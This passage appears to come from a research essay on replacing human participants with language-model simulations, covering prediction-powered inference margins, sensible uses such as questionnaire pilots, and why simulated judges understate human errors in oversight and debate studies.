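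| Simulated answers that match the person's | Margin with λ = 1 | Margin with the best λ | People needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | – | 6.9 points | 200 |
| 70% | 7.7 points | 6.4 points | 235 |
| 80% | 6.3 points | 5.6 points | 305 |
| 90% | 4.5 points | 4.3 points | 525 |

At 80% agreement, 5,000 simulated people are worth about 105 real ones. At 70%, applying the full correction gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the simulation. Most simulations so far would probably give modest savings. In an experiment, the team has to apply the correction separately in each condition, because the simulation's error may differ between conditions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that helps a team choose a method and split its budget between people and predictions.

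### What simulated participants are good for

Simulated participants are most useful when a mistake would do little harm and real people will check the result. A team can run a draft questionnaire through them to find missing answer options or instructions that make no sense. It can also have them rank 50 messages, then test the top ten on people. That test should include a few randomly chosen low-ranked messages to check whether the simulated ranking missed good ones.

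Simulated participants can also suggest ideas worth testing. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of decision-making from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur, and some of these theories generalised to experiments on people. When a simulation predicts an unexpected result, researchers can test it on people, and the worst outcome is a wasted study if the prediction is wrong.

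Using simulated effect sizes to plan a sample size is riskier. In Park and colleagues' study, even the simulations that used both interviews and surveys overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9. A team that relied on an estimate inflated by that much would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people it needed (1/4.9²).

Simulations alone are also a poor way to find out what a population thinks. They are least reliable on new issues and small groups, where a survey would be most useful, and researchers can't tell from the simulated data how large the error is.

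### Why simulated judges can't replace human ones

Alignment researchers often study human judges because people may make mistakes that models don't. Suppose padding an argument moves human verdicts by 9 points but moves a model's verdicts by only 2, even when the model plays a person. An experiment on simulated judges will then find an effect of about 2 points. Adding thousands more simulated judges will make that estimate more precise, but it will still be about 7 points too low.

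Using language models in place of people will probably make protocols look safer than they are. In Park's economic games, simulated players made choices closer to the most profitable one than real players did, and using interviews didn't narrow the gap. In the study of post-training by Binz and colleagues, reasoning was one of the two areas where assistants differed most from base models. The persona-based judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* were also more accurate than the people they represented.

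Language models are better used for screening, although the AI screen that Liu and colleagues used would have removed any trick that fools people but none of the models. A team could check for such tricks by letting a random share of the arguments skip the screen and testing them on people.

A team can still use prediction-powered inference to estimate human judges' accuracy. A pollster only needs to subtract the 6-point difference between people and their simulated counterparts, but in a study of oversight, the difference between real and simulated judges may be the main result, so the team needs enough real judges to measure it precisely.
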